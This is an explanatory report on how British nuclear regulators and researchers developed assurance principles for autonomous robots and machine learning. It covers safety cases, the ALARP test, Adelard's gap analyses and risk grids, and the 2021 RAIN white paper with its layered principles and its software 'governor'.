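# How safety regulators and researchers write assurance principles together for new autonomous technology

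## Regulators, safety cases and what an assurance principle is

An assurance principle is a short statement of what the developer of a technology should do, or be able to show, before people rely on that technology in dangerous work. It leaves the method to the developer. For example, one principle for nuclear sites is that an autonomous robot should keep a remote-control option, so that an operator can make it safe if its software fails. The developer still chooses the radio link, the control panel and the tests.

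Assurance means "justified confidence in a property", usually safety. The definition comes from RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper from a British university research programme called Robotics and AI in Nuclear. The confidence must rest on evidence, but it is not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, adds that more assurance costs more money. Too little assurance leads people either to use a system while it is still unsafe or to delay it too long and lose its benefits.

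Regulators normally draft their own texts and then consult on them. Occasionally their staff write one jointly with researchers, often for machines that hardly anyone uses yet. The best-documented case is British nuclear robotics. Three staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety and security at the UK's licensed nuclear sites, helped write the 2021 white paper. There are other cases in drones, aviation, offshore work and shipping, and governments and companies now face a similar task with the most capable AI models.

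### Who has to prove what

British safety law gives the main responsibility to one organisation, which regulators call the dutyholder. On a nuclear site this is the licensee, the company that holds the site licence. The licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for nuclear safety, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles ONR inspectors use to judge nuclear safety. If the licensee buys a robot from a small engineering firm, the firm supplies designs and test results and has some duties of its own, but the licensee must justify using the robot on its site.

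The regulator judges that justification and can take enforcement action, but a court ultimately decides whether the dutyholder broke the law. Researchers have no formal role. They are not required to prove anything and cannot approve anything, so their influence depends on what developers, dutyholders and inspectors choose to use from their work.

If a case reaches court, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused dutyholder to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked for the burden to move to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). The section is still in force, and it gives dutyholders a strong incentive to write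 down their reasoning before anything goes wrong.

### Goals, and how much safety is enough

Prescriptive regulation sets a fixed requirement, such as a numerical limit on radiation dose, or a fixed means of meeting one. Goal-setting regulation states the outcome and leaves the means to the dutyholder. Inspectors can quickly check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but the rule suits only the machines its drafters had in mind. A goal also covers machines nobody foresaw, but whether the dutyholder has done enough to meet it is open to argument. British nuclear regulation uses both kinds but relies mainly on goals. ONR (2024) describes the regime as technology-neutral, with AI subject to the same regulatory principles as everything else.

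The central goal of the 1974 Act is that employers protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and inspectors usually speak of reducing risk to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A dutyholder may decline a further safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors reissued in October 2025, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the dutyholder do, and why should it not do it? The dutyholder's ability to pay for the measure is not a factor.

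A small wheeled robot might patrol a store of radioactive waste drums and measure radiation so that workers need not go in. If a second position sensor would cost £20,000 and avert harm to workers worth £4,000 over the robot's life, the cost is five times the benefit. No law fixes the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. By his figure for workers, the licensee could leave the sensor out at £20,000 but would have to fit it at £10,000. ONR accepts such sums only as support for a reasoned argument.

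Dutyholders seldom need the arithmetic. They mostly apply relevant good practice, meaning the controls that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient in similar circumstances. The law does not require the best possible controls. Good practice has no legal force of its own, so a dutyholder may use other controls if they protect people equally well.

The arrangement works less well for new machines. ONR acknowledges that in novel cases good practice is usually only the starting point for a fuller demonstration. Existing engineering standards cover the patrol robot's brakes and wiring, but according to the white paper, in 2021 they did not cover the software that chose its route. The white paper was offered as an "add-on" to standards that gave no guidance on autonomy. An assurance principle for a new technology is an early attempt to describe what good practice will look like.

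### The safety case

The dutyholder sets out its justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. Every nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case. A safety case usually starts with claims (what the dutyholder asserts), followed by arguments (why the evidence is enough) and then the evidence itself.

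For the patrol robot, one claim might be that it will never strike the barrier in front of the drums. The argument is that the software brakes the robot when it enters a buffer zone 0.6 metres deep, and that the robot can stop within that distance. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot stops in 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. The evidence would include braking trials on the floor of the store, tests of the speed limiter and checks on the software that tracks the robot's position.

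The layout makes weak points easy to find. An inspector could ask how far the position estimate can drift. If it can drift 0.3 metres, the robot may need 0.65 metres in all. The buffer is then too shallow, and the claim fails however good the braking trials were.

A safety case also sets out how reliable each part of a system must be. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a presentation to a workshop on nuclear robotics, uses a simplified example in which a crane lifts waste out of an old silo and the main danger is a sudden release of hydrogen. The example has three independent safeguards. The most important is natural ventilation, and ONR expects safeguards in that top class to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Argon gas is second. The third is a programmable device that stops the crane's grab from digging too deep, in a class where ONR tolerates one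 failure in every 10 to 100 demands. The most complex component therefore has the lowest reliability requirement. A developer of autonomous machines can likewise start with jobs in which simpler safeguards would catch a failure.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 servicemen, and the official review found that the aircraft's safety cases had missed the hazards behind the fire. ONR gave the roboticists at the workshop the review's list of common failings, which included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators and documents that go unused. Problems with safety cases have persisted in the nuclear industry. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, the regulator's deputy director for standards, said new guidance was meant to restore safety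 cases to their original purpose as "a practical tool" for managing risk.

### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

RAIN's white paper distinguishes autonomous systems from simpler machines that also run without a person at the controls. An automatic system reacts to inputs in a pre-programmed way, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on. An adaptive system adjusts to feedback from its surroundings, usually to hold some quantity steady, and engineers can describe it with differential equations. An autonomous system makes decisions based on its own goals and its assessment of the situation.

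The paper illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic one follows the same path every time, and an adaptive one spends longer on the dirtiest patch. An autonomous one could do either, or could decide not to clean because someone in the house is asleep.

The boundary between automatic and autonomous is less sharp than the example suggests. A cleaner with one fixed rule, never to run while someone is asleep, would behave identically that night but count as automatic. The difference lies in how the machine reaches its choice, particularly whether it can cope with a situation that no programmer listed. Dstl draws the same distinction and observes that the ability to respond to the unexpected makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure. A licensee can test an automatic patrol robot on its one route, but for an autonomous robot it has to support a claim about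 routes that the robot has not yet chosen.

### From research report to statute

The legal force of a sentence such as "the robot should keep a remote-control option" depends on the kind of document it appears in. The table lists these documents from weakest to strongest under British health and safety law.

| Text | Who issues it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | Researchers | Nothing |
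| White paper of principles | Researchers, sometimes with regulator staff | Nothing, though developers and inspectors may draw on it |
| Technical standard | Bodies such as the British Standards Institution | Nothing by itself, but a regulator may accept it as good practice |
| Regulator's principles and guidance | ONR or HSE | Inspectors judge by it; a dutyholder may depart from it if the outcome is as safe |
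| Approved code of practice | The regulator, with a minister's consent | A dutyholder that departs from it must prove that its own measures were as effective |
| Regulations and licence conditions | Ministers make regulations; ONR attaches conditions to site licences | Dutyholders must comply |
| Act of Parliament | Parliament | Dutyholders must comply |

The middle rows follow ONR's estimate of how much weight each source would carry in court, which puts the regulator's own guidance ahead of technical standards. Guidance has more practical force than its voluntary status suggests. HSE tells employers that following its guidance is not compulsory, but that those who do "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law". Approved codes have even more force. The law firm Howes Percival warns that an employer in breach of one will struggle to prove that its own measures were "every bit as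 effective".

Texts that set out "principles" differ in authority. Matt Luckcuck, the computer scientist who led the 2021 white paper, described this kind of paper in *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (2022) as a basis for further consultation and discussion. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles have more authority because inspectors work from them, but most are not legal requirements. In its 2026 draft, ONR uses "must" in the few fundamental principles that closely reflect legal and international obligations, and mostly "should" in the rest. The draft would replace *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR last revised in 2020. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), a notice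 from the NIA, the industry's trade body.

### When to write

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in a 1980 book that society can still steer a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The standard example is the car, whose design was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog it would cause.

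*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that experience since 1980 refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, in which every safety rule is either premature or too late. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or flows of energy, and regulators can deal with those early. Nuclear power and civil aviation pose rarer and less predictable dangers, but in the article's assessment both have good safety records, because designers build in layers of protection and a few competent organisations run the equipment. Control is harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, or when its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

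The patrol robot poses both familiar and less familiar hazards. It can crush a hand or carry contamination out of the store, and engineers have understood those hazards for decades. Its software can also misread a camera image and plan a route based on the mistake. That hazard is less familiar, and early principles for it rest partly on guesses. Little operating experience was available when the white paper was written. Even in April 2024, ONR reported that no one in the civil nuclear sector had used AI for a critical safety or security function.

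Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and making decisions that people can later correct. A voluntary principle fits this advice better than a statute, because regulators and researchers can revise it without going to Parliament. But a developer may ignore it and then present a finished design that is expensive to change.

### What each side wants from a joint text

ONR wrote in 2024 that some companies stay with old methods, even when newer ones might be safer, because they have preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept. It hoped that working with industry and universities would reduce this uncertainty, contribute to good practice and build its own staff's knowledge of AI. It also wanted to influence what researchers study. At the 2018 workshop, it described its "key role in directing research" within an industry forum on control systems, where it steered projects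 towards topics that would help it regulate.

Researchers want their robots to be used outside the laboratory. In an article for Policy@Manchester (2022), the academics who worked on the white paper described dirty, dangerous, dull or distant jobs for robots, from maintaining reactors to repairing wind turbines in the North Sea. No licensee will send a robot to do such work without a safety case, and researchers who know early what inspectors will look for can design for it. Some of the same academics later worked with a wider range of organisations. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies from different sectors.

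Researchers also have a professional stake in which methods count as evidence. The white paper repeatedly recommends formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a given property. Two of its authors belonged to a university group that specialises in verifying autonomous systems. The recommendation may well be right, since physical tests cannot cover every situation a robot will meet. But a developer whose product depends on machine learning, which is harder to verify with formal methods, might have written the recommendation differently.

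## Deciding whether new principles are needed and who would use them

Before anyone drafts a principle, someone has to check the existing rules for gaps in how they cover the new technology. This gap analysis may show that the existing rules are good enough. If they are not, the next step is to establish whether anyone has the authority to use new principles.

### How Adelard read the nuclear rules

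In 2020 ONR asked Adelard, a London consultancy that specialises in safety cases, whether British nuclear regulation could cope with machine learning. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Adelard's analysis became ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021).

Adelard worked from the top down. It began with the fundamental principles, the highest tier of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, and picked out three that machine learning might strain:

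- The organisation in charge of a site has the prime responsibility for its safety. Does that responsibility weaken if software makes the decisions?
- Protection must be as high as is reasonably practicable. If a licensee says that an AI adviser makes its operators safer, how would it show that the adviser is reliable?
- Dutyholders must understand and control their hazards. What does it mean to "understand" a system whose reasoning nobody can follow step by step?

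Adelard used these questions to draw up a list of themes, including human factors, reliability, security and data. It then searched the detailed principles, and the technical assessment guides that help inspectors apply them, for every clause related to each theme. It noted beside each clause what would be hard to apply to a learning system.

### What held and what needed reinterpreting

Adelard found the principles themselves "strong" and thought most of the difficulty was in the guidance beneath them. Some rules needed no change. For example, a licensee must be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and accept the work it buys in, and Adelard thought a licensee could do that even for a component whose inner workings are opaque.

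Other existing principles already gave fairly clear answers. One is that designers of safety systems should avoid complexity, so a licensee that wants to use machine learning would have to explain why a simpler method could not do the job. Another prohibits any easy way to alter a safety system's logic outside controlled maintenance, which appears to rule out software that keeps learning while in service.

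Only one of the human factors principles looked doubtful, the principle that designers should minimise dependence on human action to keep a plant in a safe state. Adelard suspected an unstated assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people, which may not be true of a learning system. A licensee that assigned an operator to supervise such a system might make the plant safer but still go against the principle.

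The guidance on understanding needed more work. Adelard proposed three levels, with higher levels for systems that have more autonomy or matter more to safety. At the lowest level, the licensee knows how reliable the product is in its intended use, which method it uses and whether it continues to learn. At the middle level, the licensee also knows what the training data covered, and therefore where the system would be extrapolating. Adelard's example is a rover that was never trained in snow. At the highest level, the licensee can explain individual decisions in detail, which Adelard considered beyond most commercial products in 2021. Adelard did not expect licensees to need that level in most cases, because they already rely on mathematical models of metal fracture that not every stakeholder understands.

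A harder problem concerned ONR's "two-legged" approach to software in safety systems. One leg is evidence that the developer did excellent work from specification to commissioning. The other is an independent assessment of the finished system, including a "complete" check of the software. Nobody can check a camera-based system against every possible image, so this requirement has to be reinterpreted for machine learning. Adelard could not easily do that, because the guidance did not explain what each leg was meant to prove. It could mean that either leg alone would give adequate confidence, or that the independent leg is only meant to test the weak points of the first. Without knowing which was intended, Adelard could not work out what would serve the same purpose for machine learning. The old rules had this flaw before AI arrived, and it is a good argument for recording the reasons behind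 any new principles.

Training data was a gap in the Safety Assessment Principles. They covered data about plant and equipment but did not discuss in detail the data that shapes a learning system, so there was almost nothing to reinterpret. Adelard suggested that training data should be accurate and represent the intended use, with extra examples of rare events. It also suggested that developers should keep test data separate from training data, because any overlap makes the results look better than they are, and guard against attackers tampering with the data.

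Most of these problems come from machine learning rather than autonomy. A patrol robot that plans its route with a conventional algorithm would raise few of them. People who commission a gap analysis should therefore decide early which feature of the technology worries them.

### Grading the risk

Adelard also wanted ONR to separate easy uses of AI from hard ones. In the 2021 study for ONR, it combined a system's importance to safety with its autonomy to give an "assurance challenge level" from 1 to 4. Adelard offered the numbers only as an illustration.

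| Importance to safety | Advises an operator | Acts under supervision | Fully automatic for part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An exploratory rover belongs in the top right cell, at level 3. An alarm that warns operators of possible faults in a reactor core is also at level 3, because it only gives advice, but that advice matters a great deal. An autonomous crane that recognises objects is at level 4.

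Five years later, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) separated autonomy from consequence. On autonomy alone, it rates the risk as low for systems that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control and high for fully autonomous ones. These ratings are relative, so an advisory system could still be dangerous if it misled operators during a critical operation. In assessing consequence, Adelard also considers whether a conventional monitor or a human supervisor would notice a failure.

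| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Designers can lower the risk by making failures detectable. If the patrol robot misjudges its position, its output may look normal until it hits the barrier. The risk is medium because this failure is hard to detect but has only a minor effect on safety. A simple independent sensor that stops the robot near the barrier would make the failure detectable and reduce the risk to low.

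Adelard left the frequency of failures out of the grid because it is hard to estimate for machine learning, particularly when the system meets inputs unlike its training data. Frequency is half of any ordinary risk calculation, so the grid can help a regulator decide which cases to take first but cannot show that a given system is safe enough. Adelard also dropped the idea of discrete levels of assurance challenge, arguing that the difficulty depends too much on the kind of AI and that research may soon make some hard cases easier.

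Adelard proposes that, instead of using levels, the industry start with simple uses and move on as it gains experience. Software that predicts when parts need maintenance could come first, since it has little direct effect on safety. Next would come systems that conventional safeguards can keep within bounds, such as a learned shutdown function with a conventional backup. Systems that are harder to monitor would follow, if the consequences of failure are tolerable. Safety-critical uses would come last, and only under tight constraints such as effective human supervision.

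Progress along this route has been slow. In 2021 Adelard allowed one to two years for the first phase of research. In March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase.

### What nobody can yet assure

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a companion to the route map, says it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software. The main obstacle is that nobody can write a complete specification for the tasks people give to AI. A developer can ask for software that finds people in a picture, but cannot list the right answer for every picture. Without a complete specification, an assessor cannot always say what counts as a failure. Even when a failure is obvious, the developer usually cannot trace it to a particular fault, and retraining the system to correct it may introduce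 errors elsewhere.

Testing does not make up for this. Suppose a licensee wants 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the trials are independent and typical of real use, the licensee needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is the number *n* at which (1 − 0.001)^*n* falls below 0.05. For a target of one failure in 100,000 demands, it needs about 300,000.

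These numbers apply to any component, but they are harder to reach with learned ones. Testers of conventional software can often check values at the edges of a range and infer what happens in between, but a learned model may fail in between for no visible reason. A person often has to judge each result, and the developer must normally repeat the tests after any change to the model or its training data. It is also hard to show that the trials are typical of real use.

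Continuous learning is even harder, because the licensee would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard also warns against relying on the confidence scores that some models produce with their answers, since there is little evidence that the scores match how often the answers are correct. Human supervision helps only if the operator can recognise a failure and has time to act on it.

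AI could still be used on nuclear sites, but the safety case would have to rely on the system around the AI component rather than on the component itself. That system must tolerate the component's mistakes or catch them in time. About 300 failure-free trials would be enough for the least demanding class of safeguard in ONR's crane example. The ALARP test also allows for benefits, and a robot that sometimes fails may still reduce overall risk if it keeps people out of a radioactive room.

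Both 2026 reports conclude that the nuclear industry needs a core set of assurance principles for AI and much more research. Adelard is paid to do such research, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its gap analysis supports the call for new text on data fairly well. The case for an entirely new set of principles is weaker, because the analysis kept many of the existing ones.

### Finding out what people plan to build

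A gap in the rules matters only if someone intends to build a machine that the rules don't cover, so Adelard recommended surveying licensees, manufacturers and AI suppliers about what they want to use and how soon.

The Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges from nuclear sites in England, had already tried something similar. While ONR would ask whether the patrol robot could damage a waste drum, the Environment Agency would also want to know what happens to the robot once it is contaminated and becomes waste. For a review of digital and robotic innovation, due to finish in April 2024, it surveyed organisations about their current work and told them their answers could influence how it regulated these technologies. It also used the results of a joint trial with ONR to plan future guidance and work out what expertise it would need, according to ONR's *Outcomes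 of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023).

A survey can find demand that a regulator would not discover by reading the rules. Organisations that already have something to deploy are more likely to answer, so the regulator should be careful about treating the replies as a forecast.

### Who could make use of a new text

New safety principles for nuclear robotics would have an obvious user, because one regulator, ONR, covers every licensed nuclear site in Great Britain. A developer that wants to sell to those sites has good reason to follow principles that ONR staff helped write, even if the principles are voluntary.

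Luckcuck and Farrell helped run workshops in the nuclear and space sectors, then compared the two in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020). They found that both sectors lacked detailed guidance for autonomous systems. The nuclear workshops, held with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), led to a joint draft, but the space sector has no equivalent.

The universities of Liverpool and Warwick held the space workshop on 1 February 2019. It brought together 29 people from academia and industry to discuss the cyber security of robotic systems in space and set research priorities. The attendees said the industry was becoming more entrepreneurial and more willing to accept risk for profit. Some companies understood the threats to their systems, but others had not seriously considered them. New companies found it hard to know what requirements they had to meet.

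The discussion also revealed that organisations outside the European Space Agency (ESA) often disregarded its launch rules, and that satellites that did not meet them might still be launched. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, an international body that develops standards for spacecraft data, had published security guidance. Nobody appeared to enforce it, and it lacked the detail autonomous missions would need.

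This evidence is limited because it comes from a one-day discussion among 29 people about security rather than safety, and it includes no count of launches. "Disregarded" may also suggest more lawlessness than there was. ESA runs and buys space missions, but it does not regulate other organisations' missions. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each state authorises and supervises its own companies' space activities, so a company that ignored ESA's rules may have broken no rule that applied to it. The workshop's main point still holds, because no single body could have required every mission to follow a new set of principles.

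The workshop led mainly to research. Its organisers published a report through FAIR-SPACE, a British research hub for space robotics, and planned academic papers that would combine threat analysis with formal verification. Practical guidance on machine learning came from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national space agencies and European industry write common standards. An ECSS working group wrote the machine learning handbook ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, published in 2024.

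Missions do not have to follow the handbook, because ECSS handbooks only give advice. ECSS puts its requirements in standards, and even a standard binds a supplier only when a customer such as ESA writes it into a contract. This can work well for missions that ESA pays for, but it does not cover private satellites whose owners never ask for ECSS standards, the kind that worried people at the workshop.

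### The choices at this point

Once regulators and researchers have found a gap in the existing rules and know who might use a document that fills it, they can do nothing, reinterpret those rules, write new principles or wait for a technical standard.

Writing no new principles makes sense when the technology has little effect on safety or nobody plans to deploy it soon. The machine is still regulated, because the general duties apply, but developers must keep guessing what an inspector will accept.

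Reinterpreting the old rules has an advantage because they already carry authority. Adelard's 2021 findings mostly support this approach, and ONR's 2026 revision of the Safety Assessment Principles is an opportunity to take it. Regulators can also work out an interpretation by applying the rules to real proposals. ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month project that did this for computer vision and data classification. But reinterpretation fails where the old text doesn't cover a topic, as was the case with training data, or where nobody recorded what a rule was for.

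New principles can fill such a gap fairly quickly and are easy to revise. They are most useful where a regulator is ready to use them. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledged that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, in a report quoted by World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. A joint text can help create that practice. However, many sets of AI principles already exist. Adelard lists some from the British government, the European Union and the engineering body IEEE, among others, and finds very little discussion of how to apply them to an actual system. Principles can also conflict with one another, and a system that meets all of them may still be unsafe.

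A technical standard would normally give the firmest benchmark, because it can draw on wide expertise and manufacturers can use it in several countries. But standards take time to produce and may leave out the difficult part. In the 2021 study for ONR, Adelard criticised ISO 22737, an international standard for low-speed automated driving, because it excluded sensors based on machine learning and required only about five tests. Adelard expected several more AI standards within a couple of years. Some appeared, but in March 2026 it still found AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing systems in use.

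## Drafting together: the UK nuclear robotics white paper

In British nuclear robotics, researchers and the regulator wrote new principles. They held their first workshop in September 2018 and published the resulting white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, on 14 June 2021.

The work took place within RAIN, which started in September 2017 with £12 million from UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder. The programme brought together nine universities and a robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and employed more than 30 full-time researchers, according to its director (Lennox, 2021). It aimed to make robots commonplace in the nuclear industry. RAIN Hub acknowledged in its *RAIN-Hub-Year-Two-Report* that people in the industry had seen safety concerns and the regulator as a barrier. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at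 the University of Liverpool, led a RAIN working group on safety cases. ONR sat on RAIN's steering committee.

ONR also helped organise the first workshop, in Manchester on 11 September 2018, with RAIN, the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and an academic network on verification. In their opening slides, RAIN Hub's *Workshop on the Future of Nuclear Robotics Safety Cases* (2018), the organisers argued that developers needed to understand how approval worked and what evidence would justify their claims, and that building robots was not the main problem. Some robots were close to deployment, and ONR was "keen to be involved at an early stage".

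Most of the day was teaching. Steve Frost and Daniel Finnigan of ONR explained nuclear regulation, and their colleague Tim Parkes showed how to set out claims, arguments and evidence. Fisher covered the problems autonomy would add. The programme left 90 minutes for discussion.

### Four robots, with and without an operator

Fisher and Matt Luckcuck organised the second workshop, held on 12 April 2019, which dealt with actual machines. Six people from ONR joined nuclear operators, suppliers, robotics companies and academics. Four organisations each presented a robot, and *Workshop Report* (Luckcuck, 2019) describes these robots.

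| Organisation | Robot | What it could already do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | MASCOT, a pair of arms that copy an operator's movements to maintain the inside of a fusion reactor | Return to a home position |
| National Nuclear Laboratory | An arm with a laser that cuts radioactive material in experiments | Plan a cut between two points chosen by the operator |
| Sellafield Ltd | An arm with a laser that cuts up contaminated waste and puts the pieces in a drum | Follow a cutting plan based on a scan of the item |
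| Atomic Weapons Establishment | An arm that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox | Nothing |

The participants split into four groups, one for each robot. Each group first discussed the hazards of its robot as it was. Many were the same as for a person doing the job, such as dust from cutting or a badly placed cut, so the groups thought existing precautions for human workers were a good place to start. Other hazards were new. For example, a robot arm can be strong enough to break through a glovebox that would withstand human hands.

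The groups then imagined the same robot under autonomous control. The laser cutters might choose where to cut and how to move between points, and all the arms might plan their own movements. This exercise gave operators, inspectors and academics a specific machine to discuss. But the organisers did not say how much autonomy to assume, so the groups may have had quite different robots in mind.

Several points from the workshop reappear in the white paper.

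| Point raised in April 2019 | Corresponding principle in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A robot also needs space for storage, maintenance and transport | Consider extending the building to accommodate the robot |
| A broken robot can bring people back into the hazard | Show that people can safely reach or remove the robot even if all of it fails |
| Designers built containment with human strength in mind | Compare the robot's speed, reach and strength with a person's |
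| Software that only gives advice is a low-risk way to check a model of the task | Try out important tasks as decision support before giving software control |
| Heat can warp a reactor and make the robot's map wrong | Monitor the surroundings, then update the map or alert an operator |

Software was largely missing from the first discussion. Most operators assumed that software would fail, so they made no safety claims for it and relied on physical safeguards. Sellafield's laser cutter had a "fuse curtain" that cut the power if the laser strayed outside the safe area. Luckcuck agreed that such devices were useful but argued that safe software could be another layer of protection. He also said that even semi-autonomous systems had stalled until shortly before the workshop because people believed that operators did not want autonomy and that ONR would not readily permit it.

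Luckcuck and Farrell concluded from the two workshops that there was no standard good practice for developing autonomous robots in a way that allows rigorous verification, although standards already existed for electronics, control systems and safety-critical software. Participants thought a RAIN document of principles would help, and by July 2020 the researchers were drafting one with ONR.

### Six authors

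Luckcuck, who had surveyed formal methods for autonomous robots, led the collaboration. He did most of his work on the paper at Liverpool and Manchester before moving to Maynooth University in Ireland. His academic co-authors were Fisher and Louise Dennis, both at Manchester by the time of publication. Fisher sat on British and international standards committees for robotics, and Dennis had worked on software that proves whether a decision-making program obeys given rules.

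The other three authors, Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles, came from ONR. Frost had spoken at both workshops. White heads ONR's specialists in electrical, control and instrumentation systems. He has more than 20 years' experience as a safety inspector and has managed research into software, according to *Andrew White*, his biography on the website of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC.

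The drafting drew on the academics' knowledge of what verification could prove about software and the inspectors' knowledge of what a licensee would have to show. In its third-year report, RAIN Hub said ONR's involvement helped ensure that developers who followed the recommendations would produce evidence in a form the regulator could accept. RAIN had an obvious interest in saying so, and having three inspectors as co-authors does not commit ONR to accepting any particular robot.

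The white paper does not record who wrote which passage. Luckcuck later described it as "co-written with help from" ONR, which suggests the academics did most of the writing. In 2020 he and Farrell expected to open the draft to wider consultation. The published version thanks two expert advisers and three early reviewers but does not mention a consultation.

### Principles in three layers

The white paper contains 42 numbered principles in three groups. The first 15 apply to any robot in a hazardous environment and cover its whole life, including how to dispose of it once it is contaminated. The next nine apply to robots under human control, and the last 18 to robots with some autonomy. Each group adds to the one before, so the developer of an autonomous robot should consider all 42. One principle appears twice, word for word: people should work near the robot only after the developer has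 shown that it cannot harm them, even when it fails.

The layers match the way many autonomous robots come into use. An operator first drives the robot by remote control, and the developer then hands decisions over to the robot a few at a time, so each step adds only a little new behaviour to check. A developer could apply the first 24 principles to a remote-controlled version of the patrol robot in the waste store, and keep most of the resulting evidence when the robot starts to choose its own route.

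### The seven recommendations

The authors summarised the paper in seven recommendations for developers:

1. Assure both the hardware and the software.
2. Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment.
3. Combine several kinds of test, and use the strongest on the most critical components.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
5. Define the robot's tasks and missions clearly.
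6. Check the system while it is running as well as beforehand.
7. Make every requirement traceable through the design and into the finished system.

Hardware and software fail for different reasons. Radiation can damage a robot's metals, insulation, lubricants and electronics, so the developer needs to estimate how long each part will last at the expected dose. Software does not wear out, but it can make a bad decision even when the hardware is working properly.

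The recommendation on ethics draws on BS 8611, a British standard for robots published in 2016. An ethical hazard is anything likely to harm people's psychological well-being, society or the environment, such as deception, loss of privacy or loss of trust. The white paper advises developers to look for these hazards early because they are hard to remove later, for example once biased training data has shaped a system's decisions. Ethical hazards can also affect safety by changing how operators treat the robot. Under several principles, data collection must not become surveillance of workers. This is a real risk because the paper also suggests logging how operators perform a task.

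Nobody can verify a robot without knowing what it is supposed to do, so the white paper recommends writing down what must be true before and after each task. For example, before the patrol robot moves to its next measuring point, its battery should have enough charge for the return trip. Afterwards, the robot should be at that point with a radiation reading stored. The developer should also define a fallback in case the task fails halfway. If a person already does the job, the robot should at first copy that person's safe practice. Studying the work with the people who do it can reveal precautions that the written procedure omits.

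Traceability lets an inspector follow a requirement from start to finish. If the robot must stay at least a metre from the drums, for example, the inspector should be able to find that rule in the route planner's design, in the tests and in the software that monitors the robot at work. Without these links, even an excellent test may have nothing to do with the requirement.

### A governor between learning and movement

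The white paper's recommendation on transparency depends on what the autonomous component does. Where software decides what the robot should do next, the paper recommends that people be able to see why it made a decision and verify that it will always choose correctly. This is often impossible for a learned component that interprets camera images, so the paper recommends placing a "governor", a component that is easier to analyse, between it and the rest of the system.

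The white paper gives the example of a classifier, which uses machine learning to label what a sensor detects. The classifier should not be connected directly to the actuators, the parts that move the robot. Suppose the patrol robot's classifier labels the floor ahead as clear, and the route planner requests a forward move. The governor could first check a laser that measures the distance to the nearest object and a record of how close the robot may go to the drums. If either rules out the move, the governor stops the robot.

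Such a governor can be a short program with a few fixed rules. An engineer could prove that it never passes on a forbidden command, whatever the distance and position, which nobody could prove about the classifier. The safety case would then depend mainly on the governor, the laser, the position estimate and the brakes. For hazards that the governor covers, a mistake by the classifier would usually delay the work rather than cause harm.

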